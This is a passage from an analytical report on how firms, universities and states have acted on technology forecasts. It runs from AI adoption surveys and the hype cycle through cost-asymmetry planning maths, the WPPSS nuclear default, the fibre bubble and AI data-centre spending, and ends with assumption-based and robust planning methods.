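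Accuracy varied greatly between industries. In late 2025, firms in finance and professional services still underestimated how much their use of AI would grow by mid-2026. Part of the variation is noise. Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group puts the standard error of the estimate for a single industry at 1 to 3 points, so an industry that seems to have missed by 2 points may have predicted correctly. Goldschlag also found that expectations began to rise in August 2024, about six months before use sped up. His analysis relies on the same survey, so it isn't independent confirmation.

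A national average can also hide mistakes by individual firms. If 20 firms out of 100 expect to use AI and 20 do, the forecast looks perfect, even if five of the original 20 gave up and five others started. Fortune (2024) reported that in an early round of the survey, about 14% of firms using AI did not expect to continue. The survey also counts a firm as a user whether it has rebuilt its operations or bought a few chatbot subscriptions, so it measures how well firms forecast adoption but provides very little evidence about whether they committed too much.

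Six months is also a short horizon. *Analysis on expected use of artificial intelligence by businesses in Canada* (Bryan, Sood and Johnston, 2025) reports that Canada's statistical agency asks firms about the next 12 months. Comparing those expectations with results would be a harder test, because the horizon is longer and reported use doubled from 6.1% to 12.2% in the year to mid-2025.

Highfill and Samuels also compared early adopters' reasons for using AI in 2016–2018, as reported in a 2019 survey, with later data on production in each industry. Productivity grew faster in industries where firms had especially wanted to offer more goods or services. There was no statistically significant fall in labour's contribution to growth in industries where firms had wanted to automate work. The data describe an older generation of AI, and because they cover whole industries, they don't show how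 many individual firms got what they wanted.

### What executives expect in the next three years

In *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. About 69% of their firms used AI. More than 90% of the executives reported no effect on employment over the previous three years, and 89% reported none on productivity, measured as sales per employee. They expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% on average and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years.

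Few executives expected anything close to those averages. The questionnaire offered five ranges of change, and Yotzov and colleagues counted any change of more than 5% as 7.5% and any smaller change as 2.5%. For productivity, 60% of firms expected no effect, 25% a small gain and 12% a large one. The large gains contribute 0.9 percentage points to the average (0.12 × 7.5) and the small ones about 0.6 (0.25 × 2.5). More than half of the average expected gain therefore comes from the 12% of firms that expected a large one.

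The answers about past and expected effects cover different periods, so the gap between them does not by itself show overoptimism, and nobody can score the forecast until about the end of 2028. A sharp change in effects is plausible because many firms have only recently started using AI. In Britain, the share using it rose from 61% to 71% during 2025. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) describes a usual sequence for technologies of this kind, in which capability improves first, firms adopt next, and measurable productivity gains come last. Among the largest American companies, *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) found a J-curve in the profits of firms that had built AI deeply into their processes, but little effect on productivity.

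The executives also have a good record, as their year-ahead forecasts of their own firms' sales and staff numbers have closely matched the results. But those forecasts were about familiar things and looked a third as far ahead.

There are some reasons to doubt executives' forecasts. The *Internet Appendix to “Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce”* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports that American finance chiefs estimated, on average, that AI had raised labour productivity by 1.8% in 2025. The gain calculated from the revenue growth that the same people reported was 0.6%. If executives overestimate gains they have already had, they may overestimate future ones. Employees also disagree with their employers, so at least one group will be wrong. American workers expected AI to increase jobs at their firms by 0.5% over three years, while American executives expected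 a cut of 1.2%.

So far, official data show very little effect of AI on jobs. In *AI and Employment*, Tabarrok (2026) reports that 94.6% of businesses told the Census Bureau in the winter of 2023–24 that AI had not changed their total employment in the previous six months. Two years later the figure was 95.7%. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) also find small effects, and think the causes of the recent improvement in American productivity probably predated generative AI.

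If the executives turn out to be wrong, the harm will depend on how their firms acted on the forecast. British firms that expected to shrink said about two-thirds of the reduction would come from hiring fewer people, a decision they can reconsider every year.

### Tests of the hype cycle

The "hype cycle", which the American research and advisory firm Gartner introduced in 1995, charts a new technology through five phases. A breakthrough attracts attention, expectations rise to a peak and then fall into a "trough of disillusionment", and the technology slowly recovers and reaches productive use. *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles* (Linden and Fenn, 2003) presents the charts as a scorecard for separating hype from reality and a guide to when a firm should adopt a technology. If the cycle were reliable, institutions could use it as a base rate and assume that most commitments made near the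 peak were premature, and that most technologies in the trough were worth waiting for.

Researchers have found little support for the hype cycle. *A simple interpretation of the growth of scientific/technological research impact* (2014) reported that attempts to verify the cycle had had little success, and its own version fitted data on research into organic light-emitting diodes only qualitatively. *Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) still found few systematic tests with data from the time. Many studies used substitutes such as web traffic, which measure how much attention a technology gets but not what people expect from it.

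The model is also too vague to test easily. *Semantic Web and Software Agents* (2025) explains that the chart adds together a curve of expectations and a curve of technical maturity, and that the literature has barely described how the two interact. Without that description, the chart cannot predict how long a trough will last, so a supporter can say of any failed technology that it has not recovered yet.

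A fair test is possible, because Gartner publishes around 100 of these charts a year, covering some 1,900 technologies, according to *Opinion formation dynamics* (2018). A researcher could take every technology on the 2012 charts and count how many had reached wide use by 2022, how many had disappeared, and how many had succeeded without a trough. The test would still omit technologies that Gartner overlooked in 2012, and it would measure how the technologies fared rather than how institutions' commitments to them fared, which is what an institution needs to know.

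### Coding the cases

No one has a proper sample of institutions that acted on technology forecasts, but the scheme can be tried on the cases described so far. The table covers institutions that made a substantial decision about money, staff or structure before December 2025 in light of such a forecast. Each case is judged as of December 2026. The table leaves out Ford and Syndio because it is unclear whether a forecast about AI led to their job cuts. It also leaves out universities' chatbot bans, detectors and subscriptions, because universities adopted these in response to chatbots students were already using.

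| Kind | Institution and decision | Forecast came true | On time | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | DEC, XCON, 1980 | Yes | Late | In proportion |
| Firm | 2U, buying edX, 2021 | No | – | Too large, hard to undo |
| Firm | IBM, automating personnel enquiries | Yes | Unknown | In proportion |
| Firm | Klarna, AI customer service, 2024 | Partly | Yes | Disputed |
| Firm | Commonwealth Bank, voice bot, 2025 | No | – | Too large |
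| Education | US radiology programmes, continuing to train, 2016 | Partly | Nearly | In proportion |
| Education | UK e-University, 2000 | No | – | Too large, too early |
| Education | Columbia, Fathom, 2000 | No | – | Too large |
| Education | Virginia, removing its president, 2012 | No | – | Too large |
| Education | Harvard and MIT, edX, 2012 | No | – | In proportion |
| Education | San Jose State, Udacity courses, 2013 | No | – | Too early |
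| Education | Georgia Tech, online master's, 2013 | Yes | Late | In proportion |
| State | US Army, motorized infantry division, 1937–40 | Partly | Yes | In proportion |
| State | US Army, tank-heavy divisions, 1940 | Partly | Yes | Too large |
| State | US Army, Pentomic division, 1950s | Untested | – | Too large, too early, hard to undo |
| State | Britain, missiles for fighters, 1957 | Partly | No | Too large, too early, hard to undo |
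| State | Japan, Fifth Generation, 1982 | No | – | Too large |
| State | DARPA, Strategic Computing, 1983 | Partly | Late | Too early |
| State | US Army, Future Combat Systems, 2003 | No | – | Too large, too early, hard to undo |
| State | US Army, few small drones before 2022 | No, it was too low | – | Too small |
| State | US Marine Corps, Force Design, 2020 | Untested | – | Too soon to judge |
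| State | Pentagon, Replicator, 2023 | Partly | Late | Too soon to judge |
| State | US Army, drones for every division, 2025 | Untested | – | Too soon to judge |

Twelve of the 23 responses overshot, six were proportionate, one undershot, and four are unsettled. Among the 19 settled responses, 63% overshot. Four of the overshoots were hard to undo, and armed forces made three of those four. One of the six proportionate responses, Harvard and MIT's, followed a forecast that failed.

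Some of these codes are debatable. San Jose State's pilot was small and stopped quickly, so a more lenient judge would call it proportionate. That would lower the share for education from four in seven to three in seven. Strategic Computing could be coded either way, depending on how much of the later progress in speech recognition one credits to it.

The bigger problem is that 63% is not a base rate, because we know of these cases mainly through people who thought them worth writing about. Suppose that 100 institutions act on a forecast and 20 overshoot. If journalists and historians record half of the overshoots but only a tenth of the others, the record will contain 10 overshoots and 8 others, and a reader will think that 56% overshot. Correcting the table's 63% for the same bias reduces it to about 25%. Nobody knows whether overshoots really are five times as likely to be recorded, but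 that seems plausible for cases like a bank that has to rehire its staff.

Undershoots probably leave even fewer records. A war exposed the drone shortage, but a college that ignored online teaching and lost a few applicants a year would never appear in such a table, and its managers might blame the fees. The table includes only one undershoot, but that doesn't show that institutions rarely do too little.

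Survival also doesn't show that a commitment was worthwhile. A company may have dropped an expert system after three years even though it repaid its cost in the first, while another may keep one running for 20 years because replacing it is too much trouble. Georgia Tech's degree is unusual because Goodman and colleagues measured what it added.

### Rates by kind of institution

The evidence supports only wide ranges. In the table below, the low figures for the first three groups assume that overshoots were five times as likely to be recorded as other outcomes. The high figures for education and the state assume that both were equally likely to be recorded. The high figure for firms counts every expert system that Gill found out of use as an overshoot, which is certainly too many. All figures are rounded.

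| Kind of institution | Evidence | Share that overshot |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | 2 of 4 settled cases; about two-thirds of Gill's expert systems out of use in five years | 15–65% |
| Universities and training programmes | 4 of 7 settled cases | 20–55% |
| Armed forces and state research | 6 of 8 settled cases | 40–75% |
| Regulators acting on a suspected risk | 4 false alarms in 88 cases, with about a third undecided | 5–40% |

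The range for firms also fits Orgvue's survey, in which 55% of leaders who had cut jobs for AI called the cuts a mistake. The figure for regulators comes from Hansen and Tickner. It is low partly because they did not count a law as a false alarm if it was merely too strict.

The upper end of the military range is probably more accurate than the upper ends of the others, because auditors and historians study large weapons programmes and reorganizations whether or not they succeed. But six of the 11 state cases come from the US Army, whose habits may not be typical.

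These percentages cover only institutions that made a noticeable commitment. Most universities never set up a separate online venture, so the share of all universities that overshot on MOOCs must be far lower than 20%. The university with the accounting degree belongs with the institutions that made large commitments if it plans to close the degree, but the table is almost no use for judging a smaller step such as changing two courses.

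A university could learn more about how often it overshoots by listing every new degree, closure and technology purchase since about 2005 whose proposal relied on a forecast, and judging each one at the date given in the proposal. Even 30 such decisions would include successes and disappointments that no newspaper covered. A university that has never reviewed its proposals may find that many had no date.

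## Deciding how much to commit, and when

An institution that knows how often others have overshot still has to decide how much to commit. Suppose the audit firm expects to need between 60 and 140 newly qualified accountants in 2031, and must decide in 2027 how many trainees to take on. The middle of that range, 100, is the best choice only if one accountant too many costs the firm as much as one too few.

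### How large a commitment

Say the firm loses $60,000 for every post it cannot fill, because it has to hire temporary staff or turn clients away, and $20,000 for every accountant it trains but has no work for. It can find the right number of trainees by adding one at a time until the next is not worth the cost.

Being one trainee short costs the firm Cu, and having one too many costs it Co. F is the probability that the firm will need no more trainees than it has already planned. The next trainee will be surplus with probability F, which costs Co, and will fill a real gap with probability 1 − F, which saves Cu. Adding that trainee is worthwhile as long as (1 − F) × Cu is greater than F × Co, which means F is less than Cu/(Cu + Co). The firm should therefore keep adding trainees until F reaches Cu/(Cu + Co). Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem, after a seller who must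 order the day's papers before knowing how many people will want one.

The firm's cost ratio is 60/(60 + 20), or three-quarters. If every number from 60 to 140 is equally likely, three-quarters of the range lies below 120 (60 + 0.75 × 80), so the firm should plan for 120 posts. If the two costs were swapped, the ratio would be one-quarter and the firm should plan for 80.

| Posts planned | Average cost if a shortage costs three times an excess | Average cost if an excess costs three times a shortage |
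|---|---|---|
| 80 | $1.4 million | $0.6 million |
| 100 | $0.8 million | $0.8 million |
| 120 | $0.6 million | $1.4 million |
| 140 | $0.8 million | $2.4 million |

A firm that sensibly plans for 120 accountants will have too many in three futures out of four. Good planning will therefore often overshoot when shortages do serious harm, and an army that overshoots 40–75% of the time may be judging its quantities well. This does not excuse the Pentomic division or Future Combat Systems, because the rule concerns how much to have of something that will be useful if the need arises, and in both cases the Army chose the wrong kind of force.

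Forecasters tend to be overconfident, so the range may be too narrow. If need could fall anywhere between 20 and 180, the best plan rises from 120 to 140 when shortages cost more than excess, and falls from 80 to 60 when excess costs more. Wider uncertainty moves the best plan further from the middle, toward the less expensive error. But the firm would lose little by still planning for 120, which would cost it an average of $1.3 million, against $1.2 million for the best plan. It needs a rough idea of which error costs more and by how much, but not precise probabilities. Some planning methods use no probabilities at all.

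The rule assumes that each missing accountant costs the firm the same amount, but the fortieth vacancy probably costs more than the first. It also assumes that the firm decides only once. Many institutions can postpone part of the decision, and for them the timing of the commitment matters as much as its size.

### When to wait

Suppose the firm could spend $100,000 to rebuild its procedures around an AI system. If the system works, the firm gets back $180,000, and if not, it gets nothing. The firm could instead wait a year and learn whether the system works, but the late start would reduce the return to $160,000.

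Let p be the probability of success, with all amounts in thousands of dollars. Investing now earns 180p − 100 on average. Waiting earns 60p on average, because the firm spends the 100 only once it knows it will get 160 back. Waiting is better when 60p is greater than 180p − 100, which means when p is below 5/6, or about 83%.

At a 70% chance of success, investing now earns 26 on average and waiting earns 42. The difference of 16 is the option value, the value of keeping the choice open until more is known. A firm that checked only whether the investment was profitable on average would go ahead at any probability above 56%, where 180p exceeds 100. Between 56% and 83%, the investment would be profitable on average but too early, because waiting would earn more.

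Waiting saves the firm 100 if the system fails and loses it 20 if the system works, so committing now is better on average only if the probability that the system works is above 100/(100 + 20), or 5/6. The firm is again comparing the cost of committing too much with the cost of committing too little, so the threshold depends on how much a delay costs.

| Return after waiting a year | Cost of the delay if the system works | Invest now only if the chance of success exceeds |
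|---|---|---|
| 180 | 0 | 100% (waiting is never worse) |
| 160 | 20 | 83% |
| 140 | 40 | 71% |
| 120 | 60 | 63% |
| 100 | 80 | 56% |

Digital Equipment belongs near the bottom of the table, because each year without XCON would have cost it far more than the program did. The universities that copied Georgia Tech's online degree a few years later belong near the top.

Falling prices strengthen the case for waiting. If the cost of the audit firm's project halves during the year, waiting earns 110p, which is more than the 180p − 100 from committing now, even when p is 1. Buyers of expert-system tools in the 1980s who had no urgent use for them were in roughly this position.

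The case for waiting is much weaker if the firm learns little during the year. Suppose that the evidence after a year is correct only 80% of the time, and that the chance of success is still 70%. The firm will get good news in 62% of cases (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2), and in 56% of all cases the news will be both good and correct. If it invests only when the news is good, it earns an average of 0.56 × 160 − 0.62 × 100, or 27.6, barely more than the 26 it would earn by starting at once. An audit firm that plans to wait should be able to name what it expects to find out. Another firm's first-year accounts would probably not be enough, since productivity often dips at the start even in installations that succeed.

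### When one error looks far worse than the other

Many people who expect AGI soon argue that governments should prepare for it even if the forecast is doubtful, because preparing too little would be far worse than preparing too much. Sarma and colleagues describe both cases. If very capable AI arrives in the early 2030s and governments are unprepared, companies may release dangerous systems without safeguards, and regulators may improvise badly. If it arrives in 2050, governments that started preparing in the 2020s will have trained specialists and developed ways to test AI systems somewhat earlier than needed, but both will still be useful.

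However, money and talent spent on a speculative danger can't be spent on present problems. Hasty regulation can favour large companies that can afford to comply, hold back open-source developers and discourage research. Nobody can count the discoveries lost when research is never attempted, so these losses are easy to overlook. Sarma and colleagues also warn that people can justify almost any extra safety spending by pointing to a possible catastrophe.

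Under the sizing rule, if a shortage costs 99 times as much as an excess, the planner should commit up to the 99th percentile of need. The audit firm is sure that it will not need more than 140 accountants, so its plan will not exceed 140 however high that ratio is. Forecasts about advanced AI have no agreed ceiling, so as the cost of a shortage rises relative to the cost of an excess, the decision depends more on the most extreme part of the forecast, which is also the least reliable.

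Planners can limit overcommitment by asking what each additional measure would prevent. If a government sees a 1% chance of a $10 billion loss, its expected loss is $100 million. A $40 million programme that halves the risk saves $50 million on average, so it is worth funding. A second $40 million programme that halves the remaining risk saves only $25 million, so the government should turn it down, even though its sponsors could cite the same $10 billion loss. Anyone who thinks the loss would be five times larger should fund both, but that is a disagreement about the size of the loss, not about whether to take catastrophes seriously. Expected losses are a poor guide to irreversible harm, which some people fear from advanced AI.

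Sarma and colleagues think that failures of preparation are more visible than the costs of excess. That may be true of catastrophes, because the public will want someone to blame. In hiring, excess is often more visible, because surplus staff appear on the payroll at once, while a shortage of trainees shows up only years later. An institution should distrust its sense of which error is worse, because it may only reflect which error people would notice.

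Sarma and colleagues recommend prioritizing measures that would help whenever AGI arrives, such as technical expertise in government and the ability to test AI systems. For dangerous capabilities, they recommend planning for the shorter plausible timelines, since building testing facilities too early is a much smaller mistake than being caught unprepared. But they acknowledge that many preparations would not be ready in time if the earliest forecasts are right. A five-year scheme to train evaluators would not help if AGI arrived in three, so a short forecast only strengthens the case for measures that can be ready in time.

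### Washington State's nuclear plants

In 1965 Owen Hurd, who ran the Washington Public Power Supply System (WPPSS), a consortium of public utilities, predicted that all new power plants in the American Northwest would be nuclear by 1985. A history of the WPPSS plants by the Northwest Power and Conservation Council, the region's power-planning body, describes what followed. The Bonneville Power Administration, a federal agency that sold the region's hydroelectricity, expected demand to outgrow the dams. Utilities predicted that demand would grow by nearly 5% a year, and WPPSS set out to build five nuclear plants.

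The organizations that appeared to agree on this forecast were partly repeating one another. Bonneville prepared forecasts for many small utilities, which reported them to an industry committee, and the committee passed the total back to Bonneville. Most forecasters extended recent growth in a straight line and assumed that price rises would not reduce electricity use. Their predictions were too high by 600 to 1,600 megawatts a year, or the output of about half a plant to one and a half plants.

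Bonneville's administrators warned of blackouts and power rationing, and in 1976 the agency formally notified its customers that it might not be able to meet their growing needs by the mid-1980s. This was the asymmetry argument applied to electricity, that if a blackout is much worse than a spare power plant, utilities should build well above the middle of the forecast.

But WPPSS also had to forecast the cost of a spare plant, and its forecast was far too low. It estimated the cost of all five plants at $5 billion in 1975 and $24 billion in 1981. Contractors were building the plants while engineers were still designing them, and often had to stop and redo work. WPPSS also borrowed to pay the interest on its earlier bonds, so that utilities would not have to raise their customers' bills during construction. By 1981, 45 cents of every dollar it borrowed for Plants 4 and 5 went to interest.

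If a shortage (Cu) at first seems three times as costly as an excess (Co), and the cost of excess then rises fivefold, Cu/(Cu + Co) falls from 3/4 to 3/8. For the audit firm, this would cut the plan from 120 posts to 90, even though its forecast of need had not changed. A utility that had predicted demand perfectly could still have built too much if it had believed the 1975 price.

Seattle avoided the worst of this. An environmental group had sued the city over its plan to join Plants 4 and 5, and agreed to drop the case if the city commissioned an independent study of its future electricity demand. The study found that people would use less as the price rose and that conservation could cover much of the expected growth. In July 1976 the city council voted to stay out. The same month, 88 other utilities signed contracts to finance the two plants that required them to pay even if the plants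 were never finished.

A consultant to Bonneville had just reported that saving electricity could cost as little as a sixth as much as generating it with nuclear power. Bonneville held the report back until October, though reporters had heard its conclusions earlier. The 88 utilities therefore made a response error as well as relying on a poor forecast, but Bonneville deserves much of the blame because it was pressing them to sign. Conservation also had greater option value, because a utility can insulate a thousand homes, check demand and stop, whereas a three-quarters-built reactor produces no electricity.

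WPPSS abandoned Plants 4 and 5 in January 1982. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Default for Washington Power?* (1983), officials and utilities reached a tentative rescue agreement in April 1983, but the bank thought it unlikely that all the parties would approve it. In June the state's supreme court ruled that Washington's public utilities had never had the legal power to sign the contracts. The utilities had promised to pay for a share of the plants' capability, not to buy electricity (Financial History, 2022). In August WPPSS defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (1988) described it as the largest default on publicly issued securities in the country's history.

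### Optical fibre around 2000

Telecoms companies made a similar mistake about demand for the internet. In the late 1990s they laid tens of millions of miles of optical fibre across the United States, while executives and officials repeated that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. In 1998 Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko of AT&T examined the available figures and found that it was doubling about once a year. Over two years, traffic that doubles every 100 days grows more than 150-fold, while traffic that doubles every year grows fourfold. A company that built for two years of the faster growth would have had nearly 40 times the capacity it needed.

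The companies also underestimated supply. Engineers were learning to send many wavelengths of light down one strand of fibre, so each cable could carry far more traffic than its buyers had planned for. Prices for long-distance capacity collapsed. Global Crossing, which had built an international network, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 with $22.4 billion of assets on its books. A Singaporean company later bought 61.5% of the reorganized business for $250 million. WorldCom, whose internet subsidiary had helped spread the claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, went bankrupt that July.

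The forecast was right that people would use enormously more data, but wrong about when, and about where the shortage would be, because households in 2001 lacked fast connections to the long-distance network, which itself had enough capacity.

### AI data centres

Technology companies are now building on a larger scale than either. By October 2026, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026). Alphabet accounts for over $1 trillion of that. *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (IT之家, 2026), which reports the same count, divides the total into $1.3 trillion of leases and $1.9 trillion of other purchases, and puts Alphabet's commitments at nearly eight times their level a year earlier.

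The $3 trillion overstates the bet on data centres in some ways. The companies will spend some of it soon and some over as long as 30 years, and it includes content licences and Meta's consumer hardware. But it also leaves out existing debt and leases that have already begun. The companies' current spending is easier to interpret. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts the combined 2026 capital spending plans of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX at up to $828 billion. In the third quarter, all of them except Microsoft spent more on capital investment than their operations brought in.

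Nobody can yet say whether this is an overshoot. *Data-Center Buildout Goes Big* cites a Bain & Company estimate that the industry will need about $2 trillion of AI revenue a year by 2030 to pay for the construction. At the end of 2025, the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $30.4 billion. Reaching $2 trillion from there in five years would take a 66-fold increase, or growth of about 2.3 times every year. The three companies' combined revenue grew more than sixfold during 2025, and other companies sell AI services too, so the target is less absurd than it sounds. But few industries have kept up such growth for five years.

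Executives have used the asymmetry argument to defend the spending. Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, told analysts in July 2024 that the risk of investing too little was dramatically greater than the risk of investing too much, partly because the company could find other uses for spare capacity. This may be right for a company that could lose its main business to a rival with better AI. But The Decoder points out that investors now value these companies partly for their future AI profits, so if a company cut its spending, it would seem to have lost faith in AI and its shares would probably fall. Executives will count that fall as a cost of investing too little, even though it is unrelated to whether anyone needs the capacity.

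The companies differ in how much overinvestment they could absorb. Microsoft earned nearly $134 billion in its latest financial year, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. The Next Web (2026) reports that Oracle's capital spending reached 174% of the cash from its operations in its 2026 financial year, up from 47% four years earlier, and that its credit rating is one notch above junk. Oracle expects its cash flow to turn positive again by 2028.

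The cost of excess would also reach people who had no part in the decision. In August 2026, Murugaboopathy (2026), in *AI data-centre race builds $1 trillion lease burden for Big Tech*, counted about $1.09 trillion in future payments by the five companies on leases, mostly for data centres, that had not yet begun and so did not yet appear in their accounts as debt-like liabilities. Suppliers and developers can borrow against such promises before the technology companies have paid anything, according to Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026). If demand disappoints, the technology companies would still owe the rent, and if one of them could not pay, its landlords and their lenders would lose money. Washington's utilities had also promised to pay for capacity whether or not they needed it, and lenders relied on those promises until a court struck them down.

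### Does overbuilding leave something useful?

Defenders of investment booms often say the money is not wasted because the assets survive. They usually cite the economist Carlota Perez, who argued in *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002) that major technologies since the 1770s have followed a common course. Financiers rush in and build too much infrastructure, a crash follows, and the rest of the economy then spends decades using what they built. In the 1840s, for example, British investors lost heavily on railways that carried passengers for generations.

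In Perez's account, the good decades come only after governments change their institutions and regulations so that the wider economy can benefit. People who quote her in defence of a boom often drop this condition. Sceptics also question the pattern itself. The economists Nathan Rosenberg and Claudio Frischtak argued in 1984, before her book appeared, that any theory of long technological waves must explain what causes them and why they recur. Perez identifies only five in more than two centuries, too few to test the theory well. The examples may also be selective, because people remember railways and fibre better than half-built reactors.

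The cases here give the claim mixed support.

| Capacity built | Who bore the loss | What was left | Who benefited |
|---|---|---|---|
| WPPSS Plants 4 and 5 | Bondholders, who eventually got about 10 cents on the dollar | Two unfinished plants | Nobody who needed electricity |
| WPPSS Plants 1, 2 and 3 | Electricity customers across the Northwest | One working plant and two unfinished ones | Users of the working plant, though its value is disputed |
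| Optical fibre, around 2000 | Shareholders and lenders of the telecoms companies | Nearly all the cable | Companies that bought it cheaply, and later internet users |
| AI data centres | Unsettled; first shareholders, then lenders and developers | Buildings, power connections and ageing chips | Unsettled |

The recovery figure for bondholders comes from *WPPSS*, a timeline in the trade newspaper The Bond Buyer. Bonneville had guaranteed the debt for the first three plants, so its customers had to pay it. The Northwest Power and Conservation Council calculates that Bonneville's rates rose 526% in the four years from 1979. In 2020 Bonneville was still paying $87 million a year for the two of those plants that never produced electricity.

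Plant 2 has run since 1984 and supplies about 12% of the electricity that Bonneville sells. In 2013, two reports reached opposite conclusions about whether to keep it open. One, written for a group of doctors opposed to nuclear power, found that closing the plant and buying power on the market would save at least $1.7 billion by 2043. The other, written for the plant's owner, found that keeping it open would save $1.6 billion compared with replacing it with a gas plant.

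Fibre was much better to overbuild because it lasts for decades, works for any kind of data, and was finished when its owners failed, so the next owner could use it at once. AI data centres have some of these advantages. Companies can use the buildings and power connections for other kinds of computing, but much of the money goes on chips, and AI hardware loses value quickly (Fortune, 2026). If demand arrives five years late, a cable that lasts 25 years has lost a fifth of its useful life, while a chip that stays competitive for five years has lost all of it.

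Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, has compared current AI spending to the company's early investment in cloud computing, which also ran ahead of demand for years. The Next Web's *Big Tech holds nearly $2.4 trillion in spending commitments for AI* objects that the earlier build-out cost a tiny fraction as much. Jassy's example is also a single success, from a company that survived and profited.

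An asset that eventually proves useful may still have been a poor investment. At an interest rate of 7%, money roughly doubles in ten years, so a company that builds something a decade early pays about twice what it would have paid by waiting, even if the price never falls. It could have spent the same money on something people needed sooner, such as, in the case of fibre, perhaps faster connections to homes.

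An institution should therefore count the value of leftover assets only if it expects to use them itself. If the audit firm can move half of its surplus accountants into well-paid advisory work, its average cost of excess falls from $20,000 to around $10,000, and its best plan rises from 120 posts to about 129. Global Crossing's shareholders got nothing from the videos that later travelled over its cables. A government can reasonably count such benefits because its citizens receive them. The people who chose to build WPPSS's plants had less reason to avoid excess because they passed its cost on to customers and bondholders.

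The university with the accounting degree may have to choose between buying and renting computing equipment for its AI teaching. If the technology companies have overbuilt, rents will probably fall as bandwidth prices did after 2000. That would benefit a university with a one-year contract, but not one that had bought machines or signed for ten years. If the companies have built too little, rents will rise at every renewal. The university can estimate what each mistake would cost, and then rent by the year whatever it is unsure of needing.

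## Setting stages, triggers and conditions for reversal

Besides deciding how much to commit, an institution can choose a form of commitment that it can change later. The table shows, for the cases described so far, what happened to six forms of commitment when a forecast was wrong.

| Form of commitment | The change came later than forecast | The change came sooner | The change did not come, or took another form |
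|---|---|---|---|
| Full reorganization | About a decade to undo: Britain's missiles for fighters (one case) | No case | Years to undo: Pentomic division, Future Combat Systems |
| Separate unit or fund | The parent organization carried on as before: Strategic Computing, Replicator | No case | Losses ended when the unit closed: UK e-University, Fathom, Fifth Generation |
| Small pilot | Time to repair the system before relying on it: XCON (one case) | No case | Over within months: San Jose State (one case) |
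| Outside partner | Partners' money covered a slow start: Georgia Tech (one case) | No case | The contract decided the loss: small for Virginia's Coursera courses, very large for the WPPSS utilities |
| General skills and capacity | Trained researchers stayed useful: Strategic Computing (one case) | Video calls and course websites carried universities online in 2020 (one case) | No case |
| Waiting | Cheaper or better products: buyers of expert-system tools, Illinois's online degree | Caught short: the US Army and small drones (one case) | Nothing to undo: American radiology programmes (one case) |

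Eight of the table's 18 entries rest on one case and five have none. Four of those five are in the column for changes that came sooner than forecast, because undershoots leave few records. A full reorganization should do best when change comes sooner than expected, so the table probably makes that option look worse than it is. Still, the institutions that took longest to recover had given up something they later needed. Britain, for example, had stopped developing fighters, whereas Columbia could close Fathom and go on teaching.

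### Checking a plan's assumptions

Deep uncertainty means that planners do not know, or cannot agree on, how likely different futures are. Assumption-based planning is the simplest of several planning methods for such situations. Dewar's *Assumption-Based Planning* sets out five steps for testing an existing plan. The university could apply them to its plan to halve the accounting intake.

1. List the plan's assumptions, including those nobody wrote down. The university assumes that audit firms will hire fewer graduates, that 100 good students will still apply each year, and that a smaller department can teach everything the accreditor requires.
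2. Find the assumptions that are both "load-bearing", meaning that the plan fails without them, and vulnerable to events. The number of applicants is one, since news about AI may put students off.
3. Choose signposts, which are warning signs that an assumption is failing. A sharp fall in applications by January would be one.
4. Take shaping actions, which make an assumption more likely to hold. The university could send lecturers to schools to explain what accountants will still do.
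5. Take hedging actions, which prepare for the assumption to fail. The university could arrange for a neighbouring one to teach the final-year courses if its own department becomes too small.

Dewar says that a typical application of his method finds at least one or two load-bearing assumptions that planners had missed. In late 2000 his team told a manufacturing company that its plans relied on continued strong economic growth. The head of planning agreed to consider a downturn, but the market fell before the company had done so. This is weak evidence for the method, because Dewar developed it and chose the example, and the company was still not ready. He acknowledges that the number of surprises the method has prevented is hard to measure directly.

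### Testing a plan against many futures

Robust decision making, which Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes developed at RAND, compares several plans without first settling on a most likely future. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes running a computer model hundreds or thousands of times to see how plans perform across a range of plausible futures. Analysts measure each plan's regret in each future, which is how much worse it does than the best choice for that future. They then look for the conditions in which a promising plan does badly, change the plan and run the model again.

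The audit firm could do a small version by hand, with the same costs ($60,000 for each missing trainee, $20,000 for each surplus one) and range of need (60 to 140 trainees) as before. A firm that hired exactly as many trainees as it needed would lose nothing, so each figure below is also the regret.

| Trainees planned | 60 needed | 100 needed | 140 needed | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | $0.4 million | $1.2 million | $3.6 million | $3.6 million |
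| 100 | $0.8 million | $0 | $2.4 million | $2.4 million |
| 120 | $1.2 million | $0.4 million | $1.2 million | $1.2 million |
| 140 | $1.6 million | $0.8 million | $0 | $1.6 million |

Planning for 120 trainees has the smallest worst-case loss. The firm reached the same number earlier by assuming that every level of need was equally likely, but this time it used no probabilities. If the firm can tolerate a loss of up to $1 million, the plan fails when need is below 70 trainees or above 136. If an agency agreed to supply temporary staff at a price that cut the cost of a shortage to $40,000 a post, the worst shortage would cost $0.8 million, and the plan would fail only if need fell below 70.

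The answer depends on which futures the analysts include. If the firm's need could range from 20 to 180, the same method would recommend 140. The method also needs a model, and Sarma and colleagues note that no model with validated parameters yet connects AI capability to changes in society. An analyst can try thousands of values for how fast firms adopt AI, but the results will not show an effect that the model leaves out.

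### Planning in stages

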